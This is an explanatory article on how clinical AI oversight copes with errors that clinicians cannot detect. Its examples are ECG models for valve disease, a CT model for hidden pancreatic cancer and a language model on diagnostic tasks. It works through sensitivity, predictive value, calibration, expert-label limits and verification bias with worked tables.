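# How clinical AI oversight handles errors that no clinician could detect

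## What makes an AI error undetectable to a clinician?

Clinical AI oversight is the work that regulators, hospitals and clinicians do to check software that diagnoses disease or predicts its course. The simplest check is to have a trained person look at the same scan or chart and judge whether the software got it right. Some newer systems weaken that check because they draw conclusions that no clinician can draw from the same scan, heart tracing or patient record. When such a system is wrong, the clinician using it may have no way of knowing.

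Suppose a 75-year-old woman has a routine electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity. An AI model flags the tracing as probable moderate or severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Her cardiologist reads the same tracing and sees nothing wrong. The cardiologist may still be competent, because according to the review *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms*, no one can recognise aortic stenosis by conventional ECG reading. The flag could be right. ColumbiaDoctors' *Can AI Help Cardiologists Diagnose Structural Heart Disease?* describes a patient in whom EchoNext, an ECG model built at Columbia University, detected severe stenosis, leading to a valve replacement. But false alarms are much more common. The cardiologist can't tell from the tracing whether the flag is right, but usually can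 from an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

### The measures of accuracy

The ground truth in this case is the state of the woman's valve on the day of the ECG. The echocardiogram is the reference standard, meaning the test, follow-up or expert verdict that stands in for the ground truth in practice. The reference standard can differ from the ground truth. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested an ECG model from the Mayo Clinic on 5,425 patients at a Korean hospital. The study counted a patient as having moderate or severe stenosis if blood crossed the valve at 3.0 metres per second or faster, or if any of three other measurements passed its own cut-off. A patient at 2.9 metres per second, with the other measurements just short of their cut-offs, is recorded as negative,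 though the valve is hardly different from one that just meets the criteria.

The delay between the ECG and the echocardiogram also matters. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) accepted echocardiograms from up to a year after the ECG. *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation* (Isleyen and Bulut, 2026) pointed out that a late scan may show disease that developed after the ECG. This concern is valid but probably small here, since half the patients had their scan within two days.

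Four measures describe how a model's output compares with the reference standard. *Validation and longitudinal trajectory analysis of an AI-based ECG model* (Segar, Lambeth and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial ECG model for aortic stenosis on 3,632 older Americans without known cardiovascular disease. The model had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 75%, but the sensitivity is uncertain because only 16 people had moderate or severe stenosis, and the model caught 12 of them. The table below applies those rates to 1,000 patients, 40 of whom have the disease, a share that might be realistic for a clinic that screens selected older people.

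| | Stenosis on echocardiogram | No stenosis on echocardiogram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the ECG | 30 | 240 | 270 |
| Model does not flag it | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick people the model flags, 30 out of 40. Specificity is the share of healthy people it leaves unflagged, 720 out of 960. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, 30 out of 270, or 11%. A cardiologist who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right about eight of every nine flags, but would miss all 30 sick patients the model flagged.

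Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is (its prevalence) as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the group that Segar and colleagues tested, 0.4% had the disease and the positive predictive value was 1.4%. Kim and colleagues reported 37%, but they acknowledge that this figure was inflated because they picked about four patients without stenosis for each patient with it, so a fifth of their group had the disease. At the 4% prevalence in the table, their model's sensitivity of 83% and specificity of 65% would give a positive predictive value of about 9%.

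The remaining measure, calibration, applies to models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk turn out to have the condition.

### Five grades of detectability

Here, an undetectable error means a wrong AI output that a competent clinician, given the same information at the time of use, could not recognise as wrong. Someone else might still find the error, or the same clinician might find it later, so it helps to grade errors by what it takes to expose them.

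Errors that a clinician can see on inspection fall outside the definition. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial in which cardiologists checked draft echocardiogram reports and could not tell which were written by AI and which by people. This hardly matters for oversight, because the cardiologists had the images. If a draft called a leaking valve normal, they could see the leak on the screen.

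Clinicians can detect other errors only with another test. An echocardiogram can check the flagged ECG, but cost limits how often doctors can order one. Pierre Elias, the cardiologist who led the development of EchoNext, says in The New York Times' *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026) that scanning everyone with an abnormal ECG would "probably bankrupt healthcare". In the table, scanning the 270 flagged patients reveals all 240 false alarms but none of the 10 patients the model missed, because nobody has a reason to scan them. Kim and colleagues could count such misses only because every patient in their study had already had both tests. The model in that study missed 190 of 1,095 people with stenosis, 31 of them with severe disease.

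Other errors become apparent only over time. Segar and colleagues followed participants for a median of 6.2 years, including the "false positives", whom the model had flagged but whose echocardiogram showed no moderate or severe stenosis. These people were about four times as likely to be hospitalized with stenosis as those the model had correctly left unflagged, so some of the flags that the reference standard counted as mistakes may have been early warnings. This interpretation needs some caution because the model uses age as an input and could partly be identifying people who are more likely to fall ill anyway. However, the association remained after the researchers adjusted for a heart-failure risk score.

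Follow-up may also fail to show whether an AI's output was wrong. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, describes a model trained on nearly 650,000 ECGs to detect atrial fibrillation from a tracing taken while the rhythm is normal. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm that may come and go. A later episode would support the model's flag, but a week of normal rhythm would not refute it, because the next episode could come a month afterwards.

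Calibration errors are visible only across many patients. Otabor and colleagues ran EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released model, on the ECGs of 45,878 patients at an American hospital. Its average predicted risk of aortic stenosis was 40%, while 5.1% of the patients had the disease. The model still ranked patients fairly well. Given one patient with stenosis and one without, it gave the patient with stenosis a higher score 78% of the time. No cardiologist could have noticed the inflated probabilities from a single case, because even if the predictions were accurate, six in ten patients with a predicted risk of 40% would not have stenosis. Across thousands of patients, the error is obvious and easy to correct. Otabor and colleagues adjusted the scores using the share of stenosis cases in the model's training data, which brought the average prediction to within one percentage point of the true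 rate.

Clinicians also can't tell from a single case whether a model's errors fall more heavily on one group. The counts that Kim and colleagues published imply that their model wrongly flagged 44% of the women without stenosis and 28% of the men without it, but a doctor looking at one woman's false alarm would see no sign of this difference.

Finally, some errors can never be observed, because detecting them would require knowing what another treatment would have done. Suppose the flag was right, the echocardiogram confirms severe stenosis, and the woman has a new valve within the month. She lives another six years. Whether early referral was the right advice depends on how long she would have lived had her doctors watched and waited, which no one can observe. Randomised trials partly address this problem by comparing groups. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of AI screening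 for structural and valvular heart disease, reports that trials of ECG models have found more early detection but no improvement in deaths or in hospital stays for heart failure. The trials may have been too small or too short to show a benefit. But even a large trial measures an average effect, which cannot show whether the advice helped this particular woman. An average of zero could mean that the advice helped nobody, or that it helped some patients and harmed as many others.

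### Inability and inattention

A clinician can miss an AI error through inability or inattention. Inability means that the evidence is beyond human perception. The review *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* describes ECG models as using subtle patterns across the whole waveform that human readers cannot perceive. In cases of inattention, the clinician could have checked but lacked the time or was looking at something else.

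Clinicians often miss things through inattention, even when no AI is involved. In *Detection of severe aortic stenosis by clinicians versus artificial intelligence*, Strange, Feneley and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that many cases of severe stenosis go undetected or are never put forward for treatment. They tested an automated alert that uses routine echocardiogram measurements, which cardiologists can read themselves.

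Real cases can mix the two. The New York Times describes a 45-year-old man whose doctors treated him for asthma until an ECG model flagged him and further tests revealed serious heart disease. Elias said that the abnormality on the tracing can seem obvious on a closer look, but that many ECGs are abnormal and it would have been shocking to infer severe heart failure from this one in an otherwise healthy man of that age. The doctors could have seen the abnormality but probably could not have recognized what it meant.

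A rough way to distinguish an overlooked error from an undetectable one is to give an expert the same material and plenty of time. If the expert finds the error, the problem was inattention, and the usual remedies are more time per patient, a second reader, a better display or an alert. If the expert still cannot find it, none of these will help, and detecting the error requires information from another source, such as a further test, follow-up or pooled results from many patients.

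Policy tends to blur this distinction. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon objects that clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and that the systems they would have to correct are "black box" algorithms. Better staffing would give clinicians more time but would not make the algorithms less opaque.

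### Three safeguards

Medicine relies on three safeguards against AI error. Validation before release compares a model's outputs with a reference standard in patients whose results the researchers have or can obtain. Surveillance after release tracks the model's outputs and patients' outcomes in hospitals that use it. Clinician override is a clinician's decision to act against the output in a particular case. The table shows which errors each could catch if everyone did the work properly.

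| Where the error shows | Validation before release | Surveillance after release | Clinician override |
|---|---|---|---|
| On inspection | Yes | Yes, if clinicians record their corrections | Yes, given time |
| Through another test | Yes, if every patient in the study has the test | False alarms; misses only if some unflagged patients also have the test | Only by ordering the test |
| After time | Yes, using old recordings with known outcomes | Yes, but late | No |
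| In aggregate | Yes, for the population studied | Yes | No |
| Never | Average effects only, through randomised trials | No | No |

Validation has the widest reach, partly because researchers can use old records instead of waiting for outcomes. Segar and colleagues used ECGs from 2011 to 2013, so the years of follow-up had already passed. However, the results may not hold outside the population studied. If a hospital bought a model because of its 37% predictive value, then used it where 4% of patients had stenosis, it would get four times as many false alarms per true case as it expected, even with no fault in the software. Surveillance can detect this if enough test results and outcomes are reported to the people tracking them.

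Override has the narrowest reach of the three, even without accounting for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough independent checking. Toro-Tobon gives the example of an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious of cancer. Accepting the output may lead to needless and possibly harmful care, while rejecting it means documenting and justifying the decision to forgo a biopsy, and facing liability if the tool was right. The endocrinologist has to decide whether the disagreement justifies a biopsy. Similarly, the cardiologist with the normal-looking ECG has to decide whether to order an echocardiogram in response to a flag that, at the rates in the first table, is wrong eight times in nine.

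## On which tasks does AI see more than clinicians, and how is that known?

If a model reads ECGs better than cardiologists do, a cardiologist has good reason to order an echocardiogram when the model flags a normal-looking ECG. Researchers have reported such advantages for ECGs, CT scans of the pancreas and written patient notes. They gave a model and a group of doctors the same material, then compared both sets of answers with a reference answer from another source. The models usually did better, but how much better depends on how the researchers measured the difference and where the reference answer came from.

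### Heart disease on an ECG

Poterucha, Jing and colleagues described EchoNext in *Nature* in 2025. The model looks for signs of structural heart disease in ECGs, including faulty valves, weak or thickened heart muscle, and high blood pressure in the lungs. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital group that developed the model with Columbia, the team trained it on more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 230,000 patients. Besides the ECG tracing, the model uses the patient's age and sex and five routine measurements of the heart's rate and timing. During training, the correct answers came from the echocardiograms rather than from cardiologists' readings of the ECGs. A model trained on those readings would probably have learned to miss what the cardiologists missed.

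The team then had 13 cardiologists review ECGs, half the time alone and half the time with AI help. EchoNext scored 77%, the cardiologists alone 64%, and the cardiologists with AI help 69%. NewYork-Presbyterian describes these figures as shares of heart problems identified, which would make them sensitivities. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval* calls the cardiologists' figure accuracy, the share of all answers that were right. Accuracy is probably the correct term. It counts missed disease and false alarms together, so nobody can calculate a positive predictive value from it.

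Accounts of the study also differ on whether the cardiologists read 150 ECGs or 3,200. The larger number counts reviews, and several cardiologists could review the same tracing. Thirteen people reading 150 ECGs twice would produce 3,900 reviews, so both numbers could be right if some readers didn't finish. The number of separate ECGs matters because, with 150, chance alone could move EchoNext's score by about seven percentage points in either direction.

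The cardiologists who had AI help did better than those without it, but worse than the model alone. On a yes-or-no question, a reader who disagrees with the model either corrects an error or introduces one. If the ECGs were similar in each part of the comparison, the cardiologists with AI help introduced about eight more errors than they corrected in every 100 reviews. The same order appears in a study of 302 difficult published cases, listed in *Nature Medicine*'s *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). Internists included the right diagnosis among their first ten suggestions 44% of the time, or 52% with help from a Google language model. The model alone did so 59% of the time.

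The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since cleared EchoNext for six uses, including detecting heart failure, valve disease and pulmonary hypertension, as Medical Economics (2026) reported in June. Clinicians can use it for free through OpenEvidence, an online platform for doctors. NewYork-Presbyterian's announcement, *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance to Aid Early Detection*, gives the training data as 700,000 pairs from the same number of patients, so the two totals may count different sets of recordings. It also discloses that Pierre Elias founded Pathway Labs, the company behind the product, and that the hospital group has invested in it. These interests are a reason to want more head-to-head tests by outsiders, though they don't make the comparison wrong.

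### Pancreatic cancer on a scan that looks normal

Pancreatic cancer is a harder test because doctors have no quick way to check the model's answer at the stage that matters most. *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting* (Mukherjee, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes REDMOD, a model that reads ordinary abdominal CT scans. It outlines the pancreas and measures 40 features of its texture, most of them after mathematical filtering that brings out patterns too fine or too diffuse to see.

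To make the comparison, the researchers collected old scans that radiologists had originally read as showing no sign of pancreatic cancer, from patients who were diagnosed with it between three months and about three years later. The researchers therefore knew about the later diagnoses, which nobody could have known on the day of the scan. The test set held 63 of these scans and 430 from a comparison group. BMJ Group, which publishes the study's journal, *Gut*, says that the people in the comparison group had not developed the disease up to three years later.

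REDMOD flagged 46 of the 63 cancers (73%), a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Two radiologists who re-read the scans without knowing the outcomes flagged 39%. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68% and the radiologists flagged 23%, although this comparison included few patients.

The radiologists' 39% is surprisingly high because the study was about cancers with no discernible mass, even when an expert looks again (GI & Hepatology News, *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*). The radiologists flagged only about 8% of the people without cancer, so they must have noticed something, perhaps a subtle change near the tumour site. Some of the cancers that the original readers passed as normal were therefore detectable. *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports that the two radiologists were three years past their residency,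 so more experienced readers might have found others.

REDMOD also raised more false alarms. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* gives REDMOD's specificity as 81.1%, against an average of 92.2% for the radiologists. Flagging more people catches more cancers even without extra skill, so comparing 73% with 39% somewhat overstates the model's advantage. But the extra flagging explains only a small part of the gap. If the radiologists had matched REDMOD's false-alarm rate by flagging extra scans at random, they would have caught about 46% of the cancers.

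Reports of the study give REDMOD's specificity as either 81% or 88% because it was measured in different groups of people. It was 81.1% in the main test set and 81.3% among 539 people from several other hospitals. In a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, the model correctly cleared 70 of 80 people, a specificity of 87.5%. With so few people, the true rate for that population could plausibly lie anywhere between 79% and 93%, so it is safer to plan with 81%.

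Suppose a hospital runs REDMOD on 100,000 people in a high-risk group, 1% of whom have a pancreatic cancer that nobody can see yet. The table applies the rates from the main test set to this group.

| | REDMOD | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged, out of 1,000 | 730 | 389 |
| Cancers missed | 270 | 611 |
| People without cancer flagged, out of 99,000 | About 18,700 | About 7,700 |
| Positive predictive value | 3.8% | 4.8% |

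About one in 27 of REDMOD's flags would be right. In the test set it was more than one in three, because 13% of the people there went on to develop cancer. Even at a specificity of 87.5%, only about 6% of its flags would be right. The radiologists' flags would be right slightly more often than the model's, but there would be far fewer of them. REDMOD would find 341 more cancers than the radiologists and raise about 11,000 more false alarms, or 32 for each extra cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people it flags and whether finding the cancer early saves them. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a review, argues that screening requires exceptional specificity because the cancer is rare even in high-risk groups.

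On the day of the scan, a doctor would have little way to tell the 730 people with cancer from the 18,700 without it, because neither group has a visible mass. REDMOD scores the pancreas as a whole, because the training scans had no visible lesions to mark, so a surgeon can't use its flag to decide where to take a sample. A biopsy that found nothing might have missed the cancer. GI & Hepatology News quotes Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, as saying that lung and breast screening have defined steps for resolving borderline findings, but that no such steps exist yet for flagged pancreases.

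Repeating the scan might not help much either, because a model that misread a harmless, permanent feature of a person's pancreas would repeat the error. When the team ran REDMOD on other scans of the same patients from some months earlier, it gave the same answer 90% to 92% of the time. BMJ Group presents this as evidence that the changes are a reliable sign of later disease. Consistent answers are better than ones that change from scan to scan, but they don't rule out this kind of error.

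The median of 475 days means that many patients and their doctors would wait more than a year for a true alarm to be confirmed, and they might wait even longer to rule out a false one. Goenka told Live Science that pancreatic cancer starts developing 10 to 15 years before diagnosis, so three clear years may not be enough to call a flag false. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026) says that REDMOD is still a research tool without FDA approval. A trial called AI-PACED will follow high-risk patients forward in time and measure false alarms as well as cancers found.

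### Signals that no reader knew were there

Some experiments have found information in medical images that doctors did not know the images contained. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google described a model that could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, which eye doctors had no known way of doing. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, the model correctly identified which was which 97% of the time.

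In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans. The models were very accurate at several hospitals, and they still worked on images so degraded that a human expert could not recognise them as X-rays. The team tested whether body build, breast density or disease explained the result, and none did.

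These experiments matter because a model that can detect a patient's sex or race from an image might use that information in other tasks. Suppose doctors at one hospital have diagnosed a disease less often in Black patients because those patients had less access to testing. A model trained on the hospital's records could use signs of race in an X-ray to predict the disease less often in Black patients, repeating the missed diagnoses. Deleting race from the records would not prevent this, because the X-ray would still contain those signs. A radiologist looking at the same X-ray could not tell that the model had used them.

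Researchers can look for the problem by comparing error rates between groups, as long as someone has recorded who belongs to which group. They can also choose their patients so that a shortcut gives the model no advantage, as the REDMOD team did by matching cancer patients and a comparison group on age, sex and scan date. The match on age seems to have been loose, since BMJ Group gives an average age of 69 for the cancer patients and 64 for the comparison group. If the texture of a pancreas changes with age, REDMOD could have gained a little accuracy by detecting older people. The age gap is probably too small to explain much of its performance, but nobody could confirm that by looking at the scans. Researchers can also match patients only on characteristics they have thought of and recorded.

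### A language model on doctors' reasoning tasks

Language models are different because they can work from notes that any doctor can read, so any advantage they have lies in recalling and weighing the information. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 in six experiments. The final version appeared in *Science* in April 2026 without "superhuman" in its title. Both models date from 2024, and Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, notes that newer ones have superseded them, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

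The most convincing experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The o1 model and two internists read the same notes and listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit. Two other internists, who had already settled the final diagnosis by reading the whole record, including follow-up visits, graded the lists without being told who or what had written them. For more than four lists in five, they said they couldn't tell whether the writer was a doctor or the model. At triage, when a nurse had recorded little more than symptoms and vital signs, o1 gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the two internists who read the same notes. By admission, when the notes contained much more information, the scores were 82% for the model and 79% and 70% for the doctors.

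News coverage gave more attention to a different result. On five cases about how to manage a patient's care, o1-preview scored 89% and doctors using ordinary reference sources scored 34%. A critic writing as allenlimd argues in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the scoring rewards long lists. One question offered 19 points across 22 possible items and deducted none for unnecessary or wrong tests. In another of the experiments, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The graders still rated the plan as helpful. Ordering all of these tests for a real patient would cause expense, delay and some pain.

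This criticism is fair, and it makes the 55-point gap a poor measure of clinical judgement. But it doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, received the same instructions and was equally free to list as much as it liked, but it scored 42%. The objection applies less to the emergency-room experiment, where everyone was limited to five diagnoses. The model's lead there was much smaller, and by the time patients were admitted, its lead over the better of the two doctors was no longer statistically significant.

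The critic also points to "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the conditions so dangerous that a doctor should consider them even when they are unlikely. In 18 teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of them from the triage information. This was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training, so the model's advantage on other measures did not clearly extend to the one most closely tied to patient safety. With so few cases, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction. On six diagnostic cases, the model's median score was 97% against the doctors' 74%, a difference that narrowly missed significance. The critic reads this as a further sign that the advantage is small or absent, which seems too strong given the size of the gap.

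*Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, from the newsletter youcanknowthings, also points out that the emergency-room result rests on two physicians, neither an emergency doctor, doing something that emergency doctors don't really do. Brodeur and colleagues accept part of this, writing that decisions in an emergency department are often about who needs attention first, where to send them and what to do immediately. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that the study didn't analyse which patients the model got wrong. Its errors might have been concentrated among older people or those who don't speak English, for example.

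A study described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* seems to contradict the emergency-room result. Its researchers gave 21 language models 29 published cases, a piece at a time. The models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time with all the information, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate list of possibilities early on. Brodeur and colleagues found the model's biggest lead at this early stage. The two findings can both be true, because the graders in the emergency-room study gave credit if the right diagnosis was on the list, while an "appropriate" list is a more demanding standard. The study of 21 models also compared them with one another, so it doesn't show whether doctors would have done better.

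### Where the right answers came from

An AI can be shown to outperform clinicians only when there is a source of truth separate from the clinicians' own judgement. If the EchoNext team had used cardiologists' readings of the ECGs as the reference standard, the model could not have beaten the cardiologists, because any disease it found that they couldn't see would have counted as a mistake. The team instead checked the model against echocardiograms. For REDMOD, the reference was the patients' later diagnoses.

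The emergency-room study graded answers against a less independent source, the patient's final diagnosis. That diagnosis drew on tests and follow-up visits after triage, but a medical record mostly contains what doctors thought to look for. If o1 named a condition that nobody at the hospital tested for, the graders would have marked it wrong even if the patient had it. The study could therefore have underestimated o1 in the cases where it identified a condition that everyone treating the patient missed.

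The five management cases had no separate source of truth. An earlier team had developed the cases and their scoring by consensus among 25 physician experts, so the model's 89% score measures how closely its answers agreed with those experts. A high score can show that the model is closer to the panel's view than most doctors are, but not that it is better than the panel, because a good idea that the panel hadn't thought of would earn no points.

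## How can an AI be validated when experts cannot supply the right answer?

Experts supply the answers in many medical datasets. For example, a radiologist marks each scan as cancer or no cancer, and developers score a model by how often its answer matches the radiologist's. This method is reasonable while the model is clearly worse than the radiologist, but it becomes misleading once the model is better.

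### The ceiling set by expert labels

Suppose experts answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and an AI answers it correctly 95% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on cases the experts get wrong. Over 1,000 cases, the results would look like this.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 855 | 95 | 950 |
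| AI wrong | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The AI and the experts agree on 860 cases. Both are wrong in five of these, and they still agree because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Scored against the experts' answers, the AI appears 86% accurate, because all 140 disagreements count as AI errors even though it is right in 95 of them. A perfect AI would score 90%, while a model that copied the experts' answers would score 100% despite being right only 90% of the time.

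If *e* is the experts' true accuracy and *a* is the AI's, then:

agreement = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *a*)

If the researchers knew that *e* was 0.90, they could calculate the AI's true accuracy from the 86% agreement: (0.86 − 0.10) ÷ 0.80 = 0.95. But measuring *e* requires cases with known true answers, which they don't have.

The formula also holds only if the errors are independent. Agreement would be 95% if all 50 of the AI's mistakes fell on cases the experts also got wrong, and 85% if none did. A developer using this score to choose among equally accurate models would therefore pick the one that shared the most mistakes with the experts.

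Training on expert labels makes a model more likely to repeat mistakes that most experts share, because those mistakes do not cancel out over thousands of examples. Random slips tend to cancel out, which is how a model can become more accurate than the people who labelled its data.

Researchers often respond by asking a panel of experts. If three experts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 97% of the time, which is better than the AI in the example. A panel works well against lapses of attention but does little when the whole profession cannot see a sign. A hundred cardiologists voting on whether an ECG shows aortic stenosis would mostly miss the same patients, so their vote would only show what good doctors conclude from the tracing.

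### An independent test that only some patients have

An independent test, such as the echocardiogram, avoids this limit, but it is only as reliable as its records and covers only the patients who have it.

Otabor and colleagues ran into the first problem when they tested EchoNext-Mini. All their patients had had an echocardiogram, but the reports didn't grade every feature of the heart. They counted a blank entry as healthy, as EchoNext's developers had. The developers had checked this rule against 50 patient charts for each condition and found at most one error in each set. But at the hospital where Otabor and colleagues tested the model, most reports had no grade for aortic regurgitation, a leak in the aortic valve.

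When the researchers counted reports without a grade as healthy, the model gave a patient with the leak a higher score than a patient without it 73% of the time. When they used only graded reports, this fell to 63%. They consider the first figure too high and the second too low, because doctors tend to record a grade when they already suspect a problem.

Patients who never have the definitive test are a bigger problem. Doctors usually order it because something looks wrong, so the patients with results are not typical of everyone the AI assessed. The resulting distortion is called verification bias. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it with an invented cancer-screening programme for 500 people. The last row of the table shows the standard correction, which the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert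 Greenes proposed.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Biopsy found cancer | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers if everyone had a biopsy | 67 | 50 |

Among people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%, and cleared 35 of 60 healthy people, a specificity of 58%. But three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Begg and Greenes correct for this by applying each group's biopsy results to the whole group. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which gives an estimated 67 cancers among all 100 people with abnormal scans. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which gives an estimated 50 among all 400 people with normal scans. Sensitivity falls to 67 out of 117, or 57%, and specificity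 rises to 91%.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to have cancer as those who didn't. This assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random", is often doubtful because a doctor who orders a biopsy after a normal scan usually has a reason, such as a lump or a family history. If only 2% of the 360 people with normal scans and no biopsy had cancer, the scan would have missed about 12 cancers instead of 50, and its sensitivity would be 85%. The recorded results would be the same in both cases.

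Another weakness is that the corrected estimate can rest on small numbers. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with one cancer it would be 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. The corrected results were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 people who all had that test.

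They found the same fragility in published work. A study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%. The estimate from a heart scan study was much more stable because it was based on 32 confirmed misses, and seven or eight more or fewer would have changed it by only about three percentage points. Precision therefore depends heavily on how many misses researchers have confirmed. This makes the sensitivity of a very good AI hard to estimate precisely, because it misses few cases.

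*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) recommends addressing this bias by giving the definitive test to a random sample of people whom the screening test cleared. This did not happen in the British prostate-cancer study that supplied the paper's data. In that study, 221 men were negative on a blood test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan, but only one of them had a biopsy, because software had spotted something on his MRI. The Begg and Greenes method would have to apply his result to the other 220, so his biopsy alone would determine whether all of them counted as having cancer. Researchers understandably did not biopsy more of these men, since a prostate biopsy is unpleasant and carries some risk.

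Verification bias is an old and common problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### EchoNext's silent deployment

A silent deployment runs an AI on live patients without showing its output to the people treating them. In one described by NewYork-Presbyterian, the EchoNext team ran its model for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients having an ECG who had never had an echocardiogram. The model flagged about 7,500 as high-risk. Over the following year, 55% of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram for reasons other than the flag, and nearly three-quarters of those scans found structural heart disease.

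Hiding the flags helped because doctors who saw them might have ordered more scans for flagged patients, and whoever read the scans might have looked harder for disease. But about 3,375 flagged patients had no scan, and the model's positive predictive value depends on how many of them were ill. The table uses 74% for "nearly three-quarters", which gives about 3,050 confirmed cases among the 4,125 patients who had a scan.

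| Share of unscanned flagged patients with disease | Total with disease, out of 7,500 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,050 | 41% |
| 37% | 4,300 | 57% |
| 59% | 5,050 | 67% |
| 74% | 5,550 | 74% |
| All | 6,430 | 86% |

These limits depend only on the two percentages, so more exact patient counts would barely change them. If the scans had found disease in 73% or 75% of patients instead of 74%, each limit would move by about half a percentage point.

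The extremes are unlikely, but the range between them is still wide. Columbia DBMI estimates that scanning everyone the model flagged would have found about 2,000 more cases "at the same positivity rate". That rate would give about 2,500 more cases. Finding 2,000 would mean that 59% of the unscanned patients were ill, so the estimate may leave some patients out.

Even 59% could be too high. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values calculated from tested patients are unbiased when the decision to test depended only on the result of the test under study. Here the doctors couldn't see the model's result, so they must have ordered scans for other reasons, such as breathlessness or a heart murmur. Patients with these signs are more likely to have heart disease. The 37% row shows what would happen if the unscanned patients were ill about half as often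 as the scanned ones, which is roughly the rate the team found among all patients having a first echocardiogram. However, some patients might have gone without a scan because they had poor access to care, and they could be sicker than average. On balance, a figure somewhat below 74% seems most likely.

Otabor and colleagues explain that EchoNext's developers distinguish two uses for the model. In the "gatekeeper" use, it helps decide whether a patient goes on to an echocardiogram. In the "safety-net" use, it prompts a scan for someone who would not otherwise have had one. The missing results matter most for the safety-net use, because the 3,375 people who had no scan are the ones it is supposed to help.

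Sensitivity is even less certain, because it depends on how many of the roughly 77,500 unflagged patients had heart disease. If 4,300 of the flagged patients and 2% of the unflagged patients were ill, the model missed 1,550 people and its sensitivity was 74%. If 10% of the unflagged patients were ill, it missed 7,750 and its sensitivity was 36%. Some unflagged patients did have echocardiograms, but doctors chose them too, so their results don't establish the rate of disease in the whole unflagged group. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports a sensitivity of 73% from the model's comparison with cardiologists, but that figure doesn't resolve the uncertainty either, because it came from 150 ECGs in a test set of patients who had all had echocardiograms.

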